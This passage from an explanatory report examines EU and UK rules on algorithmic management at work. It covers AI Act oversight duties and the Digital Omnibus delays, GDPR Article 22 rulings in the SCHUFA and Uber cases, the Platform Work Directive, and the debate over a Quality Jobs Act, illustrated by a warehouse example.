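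The division of duties now depends on who added the ranking. If the supplier sells it as a feature, the supplier has the provider's duties and the warehouse has the deployer's. If the warehouse adds it without the supplier, perhaps by connecting the database to a general-purpose chatbot and asking for the best 200 candidates, the warehouse becomes the provider. Article 25 applies because the warehouse has changed the system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk when it wasn't before. The warehouse would then have to carry out risk management, write technical documentation and design the oversight, even if it only wanted to reduce its recruiters' reading.

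The original supplier must then help by providing documentation, explaining known limitations and failures, and giving access for testing. This duty does not apply if the supplier has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Many suppliers will probably put such a clause in their terms, which would leave employers with the provider's duties but without this help.

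In the third version, the tool sends rejections to everyone outside the top 200, and no recruiter looks at them. The tool remains high-risk, but it may need a new conformity assessment, the procedure for establishing that a system meets the Act's requirements. The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose.

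If the original assessment relied on recruiters reading the ranking before anyone was rejected, automatic rejection removes that safeguard and very likely counts as a substantial modification. If an employer makes such a change itself, it becomes the provider and has to carry out the new conformity assessment. If the supplier had assessed automatic rejection from the start, the warehouse could switch it on without a new assessment, as long as it followed the instructions. Data protection law separately restricts decisions made without human involvement.

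Whether a system needs a new assessment depends on what the provider originally planned for, and only indirectly on how much more the system may do. The number of people affected can rise without triggering one. If the company extended the tool from 2,000 applicants at one warehouse to 200,000 across Europe, neither the design nor the purpose would necessarily change, yet one error could affect a hundred times as many people. The provider of a CV tool also carries out its own assessment, because only biometric systems, among those in Annex III, can require an outside assessor.

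### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The duties for systems on the Annex III list, which includes software used in hiring and managing staff, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The legislators explained that the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready.

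| Provision | Who has the duty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4: AI literacy | Provider and deployer | Since 2 February 2025; weaker since 27 July 2026 |
| Article 5: prohibited practices | Provider and deployer | Since 2 February 2025; two more bans since 2 December 2026 |
| Article 9: risk management | Provider | From 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14: design for human oversight | Provider | From 2 December 2027 |
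| Article 25: becoming a provider | Whoever changes or rebrands the system | From 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26: competent overseers | Deployer | From 2 December 2027 |
| Article 27: impact assessment | Public bodies and some private deployers | From 2 December 2027 |

As of December 2026, the AI Act does not yet require employers to have a competent person oversee a CV-ranking tool, but it already bans some uses of AI at work. For example, employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions from their faces, except for medical or safety reasons.

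Older systems may stay outside the rules for much longer. If a system is on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply only once its design changes significantly after that date. A single lawful sale before then also exempts later copies of the same model. If a provider has sold one copy of a CV-ranking tool by that date, an employer that buys the same model in 2029 will not have to assign a competent overseer under Article 26.

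A recital of the original Act treats a significant change as in substance the same as a substantial modification. On that reading, the duties would begin if someone changed the old ranking tool to reject applicants by itself, unless the provider had planned for this from the start. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not they are changed. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect, but some systems will still be exempt then.

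The Omnibus also weakened the duty on AI literacy, which covers all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that staff who work with AI had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee any individual a specific level. They still have to consider what their staff already know, and where and on whom the system will be used.

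The reference page *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes this as a change from a duty of result to a duty of effort. That slightly exaggerates the change, because the old version also required only best efforts. But those efforts had to aim at a sufficient level, and an authority could have asked an employer why its staff fell short of it. It is harder to see how an employer could breach the new version except by doing nothing.

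The European Union's legislators argued that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular, and that AI literacy should be a priority whether or not there are penalties. They also required the Commission to publish practical examples, and both the Commission and the member states to support employers' efforts.

Article 26 requires training that is closer to what Ana's manager needs than general AI literacy is, and the Omnibus did not change that requirement. Until Article 26 applies, though, the Act's only requirement for her training is the weakened Article 4.

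### Fines, standards and official guidance

Once the duties apply, a provider that neglects Article 9 or 14, or a deployer that neglects Article 26, can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The ceiling for prohibited practices is €35 million or 7%, according to the legal database Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. The maximum is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. The Omnibus extended the lower maximum to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the medium-sized category. The warehouse, with 300 workers, would probably qualify. If its turnover were €60 million, its maximum fine would fall from €15 million to €1.8 million.

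Articles 4 and 27 are not among the provisions that carry the €15 million ceiling. The consequences for a company that ignores AI literacy, or a ministry that skips its impact assessment, will therefore depend mostly on national rules.

Providers will be able to show compliance by following harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. If a system meets such a standard, authorities presume that it meets the corresponding requirements of the Act. The draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-1, also covers logging and transparency and was still in development in December 2025. It may determine much of what Article 14 means in practice, so it matters who writes it and how. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for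 more openness in that process.

The general part of the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*. These guidelines cover which systems are high-risk. Separate guidelines will explain the duties, and the Omnibus requires them to cover Article 26 too.

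Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has already published a guideline on how to carry out human oversight (AESIA, 2025). The guideline, which companies in a Spanish pilot programme helped develop, is not binding either. AESIA recommends a human in the loop for most high-risk uses, with a person validating each action even when there are many. It discourages a human on the loop, which it defines as someone who can reverse an action afterwards, because harm to people's rights may be difficult to undo. The CV tool that rejects applicants by itself would at best have a human on the loop, and only if someone could reopen the rejections.

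AESIA expects the deployer to choose the level of autonomy and the provider to build the mechanisms for it. At every level, people must be able to switch the system off immediately, and there should be a plan for continuing the work without it. The system should also record what it proposed and what the person decided. The warehouse could use this record to see whether its recruiters ever disagree with the ranking.

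The guideline's most practical idea is a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs to test the people who check it. In one example, software that helps officials award social aid proposes an amount that does not fit a family's income and needs. The official has to notice the error, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the right amount. In another, a doctor has to catch an unsuitable insulin dose.

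AESIA would allow forced errors only in testing and training, because one in live use could cause a real mistake. X-ray screening, by contrast, uses fictional threats during live work. AESIA's approach is safer, but people tend to pay attention when they know they are being tested. A recruiter who spots a bad ranking in a test may still miss one on the 250th application of the day. The guideline also does not specify how many errors a reviewer has to catch. An organisation could document all 32 items on the list at the end of the guideline without knowing whether its oversight works.

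### Whether the Act should define effective oversight

The same objection applies to the Act. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee systems "effectively", but it does not define effectiveness or provide a way to measure it. It sets no share of errors that overseers must catch and no minimum time per decision. Suppose the provider of the CV tool supplies a good manual, clear explanations and a stop button, and the warehouse appoints a trained recruiter with full authority to override the tool. Both can argue that they have complied with Articles 14 and 26, even if the recruiter has approved every rejection for a year. Neither article has an equivalent of Sterz and colleagues' condition that overseers should want to reduce the risk.

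One argument against setting a required level of effectiveness in a general law is that it depends on the context. A doctor who checks insulin doses has to catch almost every dangerous error, and may have only a few patients to review. A manager who checks leave requests can miss some errors, provided that workers can complain early enough to still take their holidays. A single threshold would be too low for the doctor or too high for the manager. The Act therefore requires oversight to match the risks, the level of autonomy and the context, and leaves the details to standards, guidelines and the people who know the system.

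This is a good argument against using the same number for all systems, but it doesn't justify omitting numbers altogether. Article 9 already requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds that they define in advance to suit the intended purpose. The Act could also have required each provider and deployer to set its own target for the people who oversee these systems and to test whether they meet it. Legislators can write concrete requirements for specific uses, as they did with the two-person rule for biometric identification, though that rule does not define what a proper check of a match involves.

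Employers can test human oversight without waiting for the law to change. Before letting the CV tool reject anyone, the warehouse could mix 20 plainly wrong rankings into a test batch of ordinary length and require its recruiters to find at least 18. It would have to justify the choice of 18 by estimating how much harm two missed errors could do to the applicants.

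## The right to have a person review an automated decision

The AI Act's oversight duties fall on the companies that develop and use a system. The warehouse's software refused Ana's request for August leave, and she may also have a right of her own. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, has applied since 2018. It bans organisations from leaving important decisions about people entirely to software, with three exceptions. Where an exception applies, the affected person can usually demand that a human step in.

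### How Article 22 works

The ban applies if three conditions hold together, according to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice:

1. There is a decision about a person.
2. The decision is based solely on automated processing, including profiling.
3. The decision has a legal effect on the person or affects her in a similarly significant way.

The GDPR's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. The CV tool that rejects everyone outside its top 200 closely matches the second. Ana's case is less certain. Refusing her holiday request could well count, because it limits when she can take holiday she is entitled to, but refusing a shift swap probably would not.

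Article 22 is worded as a "right", which suggests that the person has to claim it. The CJEU reads it as a prohibition in principle, so the warehouse could break the law even if no rejected applicant ever complained. Automated rejection would be lawful only if one of these exceptions applied:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
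- The person has given explicit consent.

The warehouse would struggle to rely on the first or the third. Its recruiters could read all 2,000 applications in 100 hours at three minutes each, so automatic rejection is convenient but hardly necessary. Consent means little if an applicant loses her chance of the job by refusing.

If the contract or consent exception applies, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, the CJEU expects that law to guarantee the same three rights. The person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or trade union membership.

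If a manager takes a real part in refusing Ana's leave, the decision is no longer solely automated, so neither Article 22's ban nor its right to human intervention applies. An organisation could try to avoid the article by having someone click "approve", or by claiming that its software only prepares a decision that somebody else makes. Courts have ruled on both defences.

### When a score counts as the decision

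SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and provides the scores to banks and other businesses. A woman known in the proceedings as OQ failed to get a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

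The CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself a decision under Article 22 if the business that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The court wanted to close a gap. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but said it had made no decision, and the lenders who do make decisions generally don't have the information to explain a score that someone else calculated. The court relied on the referring German court's finding that banks refuse the loan in almost all cases when a consumer's score is too low.

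A bank employee's signature therefore does not take the score outside Article 22. How she uses the score matters mainly as evidence of how much weight it carries in the decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor's presumption of automation rests on similar reasoning.

The judgment does not define "strongly". If banks follow the score in almost all cases, that is enough, but a bank that overruled one low score in five could argue that its staff make the decisions. It is also unclear how far the reasoning extends beyond cases with three parties. If an outside supplier ranks the warehouse's applicants and the recruiters never look past the top 200, the ranking looks much like a SCHUFA score. If the warehouse runs the ranking itself, the case for applying the judgment is weaker, because an applicant can demand the explanation from the company that rejected her.

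OQ complained to Hesse's data protection commissioner in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023. Under that ruling, scoring of this kind is unlawful unless an exception applies. The German court doubted that Germany's law on credit scores provided one, since that law regulates the use of scores but not their calculation.

### The Uber and Ola rulings

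In the Netherlands, Uber argued instead that its staff had made the decisions. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands* describes three linked cases. Four drivers, three based in the UK and one in Portugal, challenged Uber's decision to deactivate their accounts for alleged fraud. Six drivers wanted access to data from Uber, and three wanted data from Ola, another ride-hailing company.

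Uber used software to look for signs of fraud. A specialised team then investigated each alert, and two of its members had to agree before Uber closed an account. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this description and found meaningful human involvement, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. But the court ordered Ola to explain the logic behind a fully automated decision. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe this as the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation.

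On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached a different conclusion on three of the four deactivated drivers. The law firm BDK Advokati's commentary *Uber judgment* explains that Uber had not shown how its staff influenced these decisions. The judges also saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. TaxiPoint reported that the staff had decided remotely from an office in Krakow and that Uber did not make their qualifications clear. The court found that their review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation published by Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who had advised the drivers' lawyer.

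Uber had interviewed the remaining driver before closing the account. The court found that this made it plausible enough that a person had actually been involved.

Both courts considered the same procedure, which looks stricter than most on paper. The District Court accepted Uber's general description of it, whereas the Court of Appeal wanted evidence of what the reviewers had done in each case. To meet the Court of Appeal's standard, an employer that has a written protocol or a second reviewer still needs a record of what the reviewers looked at, what they could change and whether they heard from the worker.

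An interview can give a reviewer information that the software lacks, such as the reason for an odd route. But it does not prove that the review was good, since an employee could listen to the driver and then follow the software anyway. For the driver who was interviewed, the court found no breach of Article 22 and was not convinced that Uber had wrongly withheld information. Software may have triggered all four investigations, but only the three drivers who were not interviewed won a right to learn how it worked.

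The Court of Appeal also rejected the companies' argument that trade secrets allowed them to withhold this information. It considered the refusal disproportionate, given how badly unexplained dismissals and penalties affect drivers. It interpreted automated decisions broadly, to include assigning rides, setting prices, rating drivers and calculating a "fraud probability score".

In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had not fully complied, because it had failed to give two of the drivers the information it owed them. According to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* by ADCU, the drivers' union, this included the factors behind the decision and their relative weight. The penalties had reached €584,000 and would rise by €4,000 for each further day, according to the Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

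### The Platform Work Directive

The EU has since written stricter rules for companies like Uber in the Platform Work Directive, formally *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). The directive covers companies that organise work through apps or websites and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. Its rules on these systems protect self-employed drivers and couriers as well as employees.

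The directive improves on Article 22 mainly by covering decisions that software "supports" as well as those it takes. People can ask for an explanation of any such decision that significantly affects them, and can speak to a contact person who has the competence and authority to discuss it. A platform can't avoid these duties by adding a human reviewer, so nobody has to prove that the reviewer's part was symbolic.

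A human being must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account, and the platform must give written reasons for the decision no later than the day it takes effect. The platform must also give written reasons if it refuses to pay for work.

If a platform suspends a courier's account on 1 March because its software flags possible fraud, it must give her the reasons that day. If she asks for a review on 10 March, the platform has until 24 March to send a precise written reply. If the suspension infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. It must also take steps to avoid such decisions in future, and may have to change the software or stop using it.

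The deadlines are poorly matched because they run from different dates. The platform must answer the request within two weeks of the request, but it must correct an unlawful decision within two weeks of making it, here by 15 March. It could answer the courier on time and still restore her account nine days late.

The platform must also employ enough people to oversee its systems. They must have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing this job. The AI Act does not protect overseers in this way. Such protection might have helped the advisers in Poland's employment services. The platform must also work with workers' representatives to evaluate how individual decisions affect people, at least every two years.

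The directive does not define what it means for a human being to "take" a decision. Two Uber employees had to agree on each deactivation, so Uber could say that human beings took those decisions too. Courts may again need the Amsterdam judges' approach to distinguish a reviewer who decides from one who only confirms.

Other provisions help workers enforce these rights. Workers' organisations can bring proceedings on behalf of workers, and courts can order a platform to disclose evidence, including confidential information. If a worker presents facts suggesting that the platform dismissed her for using her rights, the platform generally has to prove that it had another reason. Fines for breaching the rules on automated systems can reach the GDPR's upper limit of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

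None of these rules help Ana, because her warehouse is not a platform. Campaigners are still arguing over whether to extend them to all workers.

The directive does not yet help most platform workers either. Member states had to write it into national law by 2 December 2026, and only four did so on time (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*). They were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, had counted three, all of these except Lithuania.

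Haász adds that about ten other states had finished consultations or published plans, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented parts of the directive. Szabová (2026) reports in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* that the main provisions of a Czech draft law should take effect on 1 January 2027. Germany had not published a draft by late September, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026).

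The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reported that on the day of the deadline, Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission's executive vice-president for social rights, urged governments to adopt the rules "swiftly, fully and effectively". About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms. Until their governments act, they still have Article 22, with its gap, but most of them cannot rely on the directive against a private company, because a directive generally binds only the state.

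### Bulgaria's rule for remote workers

Bulgaria already has a simpler right to a review, though only for people who work remotely. TransFormWork 2's *Guidelines for monitoring and managing the AI at company level* (2026) describe how it works under the 2024 amendment to the Labour Code. If an algorithmic management system makes a decision that affects an employee's rights, she can send a written request for a review to her employer or an official the employer designated. Someone then reviews the decision, and she must receive official notice of whether it was "correct" or "incorrect".

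The Bulgarian social partners call this right the human-in-control principle. It is much narrower than the guarantee in the 2020 European agreement, since it applies only after the system has decided and only if the employee asks for a review. But unlike the European agreement, it gives employees a definite procedure. They also do not have to show that the decision was as serious as a refused loan.

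Only people who work remotely can use this procedure. If software at a Bulgarian warehouse refused leave to a forklift driver and to a payroll clerk who works from home, both for the same bad reason, only the clerk could use it. The limit exists because the rule came out of negotiations about remote work, but that does not justify excluding other workers.

The guidelines mention no deadline for the review and no duty to give reasons. If the reviewer answered only "correct", the clerk would learn little and could not tell whether the reviewer had checked anything beyond the system's own output.

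### The British approach

The UK kept the GDPR as national law when it left the EU, but it has since relaxed the ban on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may generally let software make significant decisions by itself as long as they provide safeguards. They must tell the affected person about the decision and let her comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions based on sensitive data.

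A British warehouse could therefore let its CV tool reject applicants without showing that this was necessary or that they had consented. The right to human intervention has become one of the main protections in the UK, whereas in the EU it is a safeguard for the exceptions to a ban on such decisions. The quality of the review matters more in the UK as a result.

The Act also treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it. The Amsterdam judges had to answer roughly the same question about human involvement. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights addressed it in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026. The committee concluded that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough", as Crick quotes it. In the committee's view, reviewers should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that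 is not simply shaped by the system's output.

This is a higher standard than the one Uber met by interviewing a driver, because an interviewer is not independent of the fraud alert if they already believe it. But the committee can only make recommendations to the government, whereas the Amsterdam ruling bound Uber.

### What the right can do for Ana

People can enforce a right to review in court, but they cannot enforce guidance. Uber had a detailed internal protocol, yet a court still had to order the company to explain its decisions, with daily penalties if it did not comply. The 2020 agreement has no such penalties.

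The remedy comes late, though. OQ waited more than five years for the CJEU's answer. Even the directive's two weeks would be too long for Ana if she asked for a review in the last days of July, because her holiday would be over or nearly over before she had an answer. Compensation can make up for a courier's lost earnings more easily than for Ana's lost week with her children. An assessor deciding on the leave software's application level should therefore count a later review as a strong safeguard only if the warehouse can still undo the harm.

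Ana also has to know about the right, and awareness of these rules is low in many workplaces. Article 22's prohibition applies whether or not anyone complains, but someone still has to notice violations. If the refusal arrives under her manager's name, she may never suspect that software made it. The European Union addressed part of this problem for platform workers, who must receive information about the systems by their first working day. Governments must also publicise the rules.

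Ana may also be afraid to use this right. The people who went to court over SCHUFA and Uber had already lost the loan or the account. The Uber drivers also had support from a union and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit data organisation. Ana still works at the warehouse, and the manager who would review her complaint also assigns her shifts. The directive's protection against retaliation therefore matters, but Article 22 contains no similar protection.

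A worker who gets a review may find it no better than the automated decision. Levitina (2024) argues in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that neither law deals adequately with the quality of human oversight. At the warehouse, the reviewer should at least hear Ana's account, and should not be the person who originally approved the refusal.

A review also corrects only the cases that reach it. Suppose a wrong forecast leads the software to refuse leave to 60 drivers, and only six know about the right to a review and use it. If managers reverse five of those six refusals, the warehouse has good reason to reopen the other 54 and to stop the software from refusing leave until someone fixes the forecast. If no driver complains, the warehouse still can't conclude that the software works well. To find out, a manager would have to check a random sample of refusals.

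## The dispute over a binding EU law on AI at work

European trade unions and employers' organisations signed the 2020 agreement on digitalisation, and both say that people should stay in control of AI at work. They disagree about whether this needs another law. The unions want an EU directive that would give all workers rights similar to those of platform workers. The employers say existing law is sufficient and governments should enforce it first. The European Commission plans to respond by proposing the Quality Jobs Act.

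### From a union resolution to the Quality Jobs Act

ETUC's executive committee called for a directive on algorithmic systems at work on 6 December 2022, while the AI Act was still a draft. ETUC (2022) wanted the directive to apply whether or not a system uses AI. It would therefore cover a simple program that refuses leave whenever fewer than 12 forklift drivers would remain, although the AI Act may not count such a program as AI. ETUC repeated its call in March 2025 in *Artificial Intelligence for Workers, Not Just for Profit*. By then it could cite the Platform Work Directive's rules on algorithmic management as a foundation.

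Andrzej Buła, a Polish member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), was responsible for the European Parliament's report on AI at work. The employment committee adopted it in November 2025 by 41 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, according to the Parliament's *MEPs call for new rules on the use of algorithmic management*. At that stage, the report was a request for a new EU law. Business groups then urged the full Parliament, in DigitalEurope's *Joint statement on the European Parliament’s INL on AI at work* (2025), to reject the annex describing what the law should contain.

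The full Parliament adopted the resolution on 17 December 2025 by 451 votes to 45, with 153 abstentions. Buła's text had asked the Commission for a "legislative proposal", but before adopting it, members removed the word "legislative" by 368 votes to 279, in a separate vote requested by the EPP. They also removed the word from the annex, by 374 votes to 278 (European Parliament, *Results of votes*, 2025).

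Parliament therefore asked for "a proposal" without specifying that it should be a law. Yet it kept the annex, whose recommendations closely resemble the outline of a directive, and cited a treaty article that allows the EU to set minimum requirements through directives. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmakers send mixed messages on new rules for AI*, thought this ambiguity was unlikely to end the disagreement within the Commission about binding rules. Pape (2026), in *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing from the Parliament's research service, describes the resolution as a call for a directive, which is more than the members agreed on.

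The Commission replied on 10 March 2026. It repeated its commitment to answer such requests with a legislative act, pending its consultation of the social partners. It also stressed enforcing existing protections and said it would consider "targeted complementary measures" only where necessary. A parliamentary source quoted in Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* (2026) called this "real doublespeak".

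Under the EU treaties, the Commission has to consult the social partners twice before it proposes a law on social policy. Twelve trade unions and 22 employers' organisations took part in the first consultation, in December 2025 and January 2026. The second ran from 20 July to 28 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026). Its five subjects were algorithmic management, health and safety, subcontracting, the digital and green transitions, and enforcement.

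As of 9 December 2026, the Commission had not published its proposal, which was due on 15 December, but drafts had leaked to journalists. Euronews' *'You're fired!' EU moves to ban algorithmic sacking* (2026) reported that one draft would ban algorithms from firing workers, outlaw emotion tracking, and let unions request reviews of flawed systems, with compensation for harm.

*Draft EU law would ban AI brain monitoring at work* (Stanciuc, 2026) described a proposed ban on using AI to assess workers' cognitive abilities from their brain data. National governments could allow exceptions, for instance to track fatigue in high-risk jobs. They would also have to make sure employers use algorithmic management proportionately. The drafts were undated and could still change. Even after the Commission adopts a text, Parliament and the Council have to agree on it, so Ana is unlikely to gain any rights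 from it soon.

### What Parliament asked for

The European Parliament's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) names the human-in-control principle and gives it more content than the 2020 agreement did. Employers should clearly assign responsibility for oversight, and the people who have it should be able to understand the system and intervene. Workers should know whom to contact. In the annex, Parliament recommended that a proposal should:

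- require employers to inform workers in writing about the systems they use or plan to use, the data these collect and the arrangements for human oversight
- require consultation before an employer introduces or updates a system that directly affects pay, evaluation, working arrangements, task allocation or working time
- have a human being take every decision on hiring, dismissal, contract renewal, pay changes or disciplinary action
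- give workers an explanation of decisions on these and other essential aspects of their employment, and a review if they believe a decision infringed their rights
- let workers or their representatives request a review of a whole system if they have a justified concern about bias, faults or danger to health
- protect workers who use these rights against retaliation, and give labour inspectorates the power and expertise to check the systems.

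Parliament also wanted to ban the processing of some kinds of data, including data on workers' emotional states and private communications, and data used to predict whether they will join a union.

Under these recommendations, Ana could ask why the software refused her August leave and, if she believed the refusal infringed her rights, have someone review it. But leave is not on the list of decisions a human must take, so the warehouse could still let the software refuse requests by itself. The right to a review of the whole system might help the drivers more. If their representatives could show that the order forecast fails every August, they could ask the warehouse to examine it without each driver having to complain.

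### The unions' case

ETUC bases its position on the unequal power of employers and workers. An employee who depends on her wages can hardly refuse when her employer asks her to accept monitoring software. ETUC therefore considers individual consent insufficient for using such systems and wants a collective agreement instead. Parliament agreed that consent is unlikely to be free in this situation, but did not make a collective agreement compulsory.

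The unions also object to the design of the AI Act. The EU adopted it mainly under its power to regulate the single market, which does not extend to the rights and interests of employees. In ETUC's view, the result is a product safety law in which providers mostly assess their own systems and private standards bodies work out the details. ETUC wanted outside assessors, with trade unions involved. It also wanted every employer to assess a system's effects on working conditions, equality and fundamental rights before introducing it, and regularly afterwards. That duty would apply to Ana's warehouse, which has no such duty under the AI Act.

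Some of ETUC's 2022 criticisms concerned the draft and no longer apply. ETUC feared that the AI Act would prevent member states from protecting workers better, but the final version explicitly allows more favourable national rules. Employers will also have to inform workers before using a high-risk system. The objection to product-safety law still applies, because an employer can use accurate, secure and well-documented software to set a pace that exhausts people.

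A third argument is that voluntary measures reach too few workplaces. When the Commission opened its second consultation, ETUC warned that non-legislative actions would not bring the change workers urgently need. IndustriAll Europe, the federation of industrial unions, republished the statement. The unions can cite the TransFormWork 2 project, which found that employers in seven countries rarely consult workers before introducing AI.

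Finally, the unions want workers and their representatives to have the right to "challenge and overturn AI decisions", as ETUC put it in 2025. This goes further than a right to have a decision reviewed. In 2022 the confederation also demanded a ban on fully automated decisions that affect the employment relationship. A person would have to decide by transparent criteria agreed with the workers' side, and could not justify the decision just by citing the software's result. The law would also have to protect that person if she rejected the result. This would help Ana's manager if her director disliked overrides.

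### The employers' case

The most detailed version of the employers' argument is a counter-opinion that 22 members of the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) proposed in January 2025 to replace the committee's draft opinion on AI at work. The EESC advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, workers and other groups. In the counter-opinion, which appears in the EESC's *Pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2025), the 22 members accept that AI "must always follow the human in command principle". They also acknowledge fears about stress, surveillance and loss of autonomy, and want employers and unions to address them through social dialogue.

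These members argue that existing law already covers AI at work. The GDPR restricts automated decisions, and the AI Act treats many personnel systems as high-risk. A 1989 directive on health and safety obliges employers to assess risks to their workers, including those from software. A 2002 directive requires consultation on substantial changes in work organisation. The counter-opinion counts 116 pieces of legislation in the EU's digital agenda and argues that changing the rules before companies have applied them would discourage investment in AI.

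They want governments to implement and enforce the existing rules first. SGI Europe's *First phase consultation of social partners under Article 154 TFEU*, the public service employers' reply, sets the same priority. BusinessEurope (2026) told the Commission that quality jobs result from competitiveness. In Pape's summary, the organisation considers job quality in Europe generally good and warns that excessive regulation could harm both competitiveness and social dialogue.

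The burden would be greatest for small firms. The warehouse has 300 workers and probably a personnel department. A haulage company with 12 drivers might buy the same leave software, but the owner herself would have to read the rules, write the information for staff and answer requests for review. Parliament asked the Commission to test the effects on small firms and competitiveness, and wanted duties to match an employer's size and the level of risk. The consultation duty would not apply to the haulage company, because Parliament tied the duty to the 2002 directive, which exempts the smallest employers.

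Employers also argue that the people in a workplace know best what it needs. A hospital and a warehouse use scheduling software for different reasons, and a general law could require both to follow the same procedure. The counter-opinion therefore asks the Commission to respect the autonomy of the social partners and leave companies room to develop responsible approaches. It particularly opposes using the Platform Work Directive as a model, because the EU wrote those rules for businesses that organise work through an app.

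The counter-opinion also cites the benefits of AI. In an OECD survey, about 80% of AI users in finance and manufacturing said that AI had improved their performance, and 8% said it had made it worse. This is good evidence that many people find AI useful in their own work, but weaker evidence about people in Ana's position, who do not use the leave software but receive its decisions. The counter-opinion adds that labour productivity per hour grew by 0.9% in the euro area between the pandemic and mid-2024, compared with 6.7% in the United States. But the AI Act's main duties did not apply during those years, so they cannot explain the difference.

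### How common algorithmic management is

Algorithmic management has spread well beyond platforms, which strengthens the unions' case for a general law. Figures on its spread vary widely because surveys count different things. Most of the figures below come from the European Parliament's resolution. The 42% figure comes from an October 2026 Eurobarometer survey cited by the labour law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*.

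| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 26.5% | EU workers whose performance is monitored by a computer program |
| 27.4% | EU workers who get tasks through a computer system |
| 35% | European companies that use algorithmic management to evaluate workers |
| 25% to 80% | Range of estimates for EU companies that use at least one form of algorithmic management |
| 42% | Small, medium-sized and mid-cap EU companies surveyed that use AI or algorithmic management |

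The Eurobarometer figure of 42% is a share of companies, including those that use AI for purposes other than algorithmic management. It does not show that 42% of EU workers are subject to algorithmic management, as people sometimes claim. A separate figure of 42% in Parliament's resolution is the share of workers who acknowledge that they need better AI skills.

Under a broad definition, the share of workers affected could still be about 42%. If everyone whose performance a program monitors also gets tasks from a computer system, 27.4% of workers experience at least one of the two. If the groups do not overlap, the share is 53.9%. The 42% figure depends on the definition, so anyone who cites it should explain which practices it includes. Ana would not be in either group if the warehouse used software only for leave requests.

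Company figures may also miss some uses of algorithmic management. Parliament noted that it often comes as part of older software, so an employer may use it without recognising it. Parliament also complained that the lack of detailed data on these systems and the workers subject to them makes it harder to base policy on evidence.

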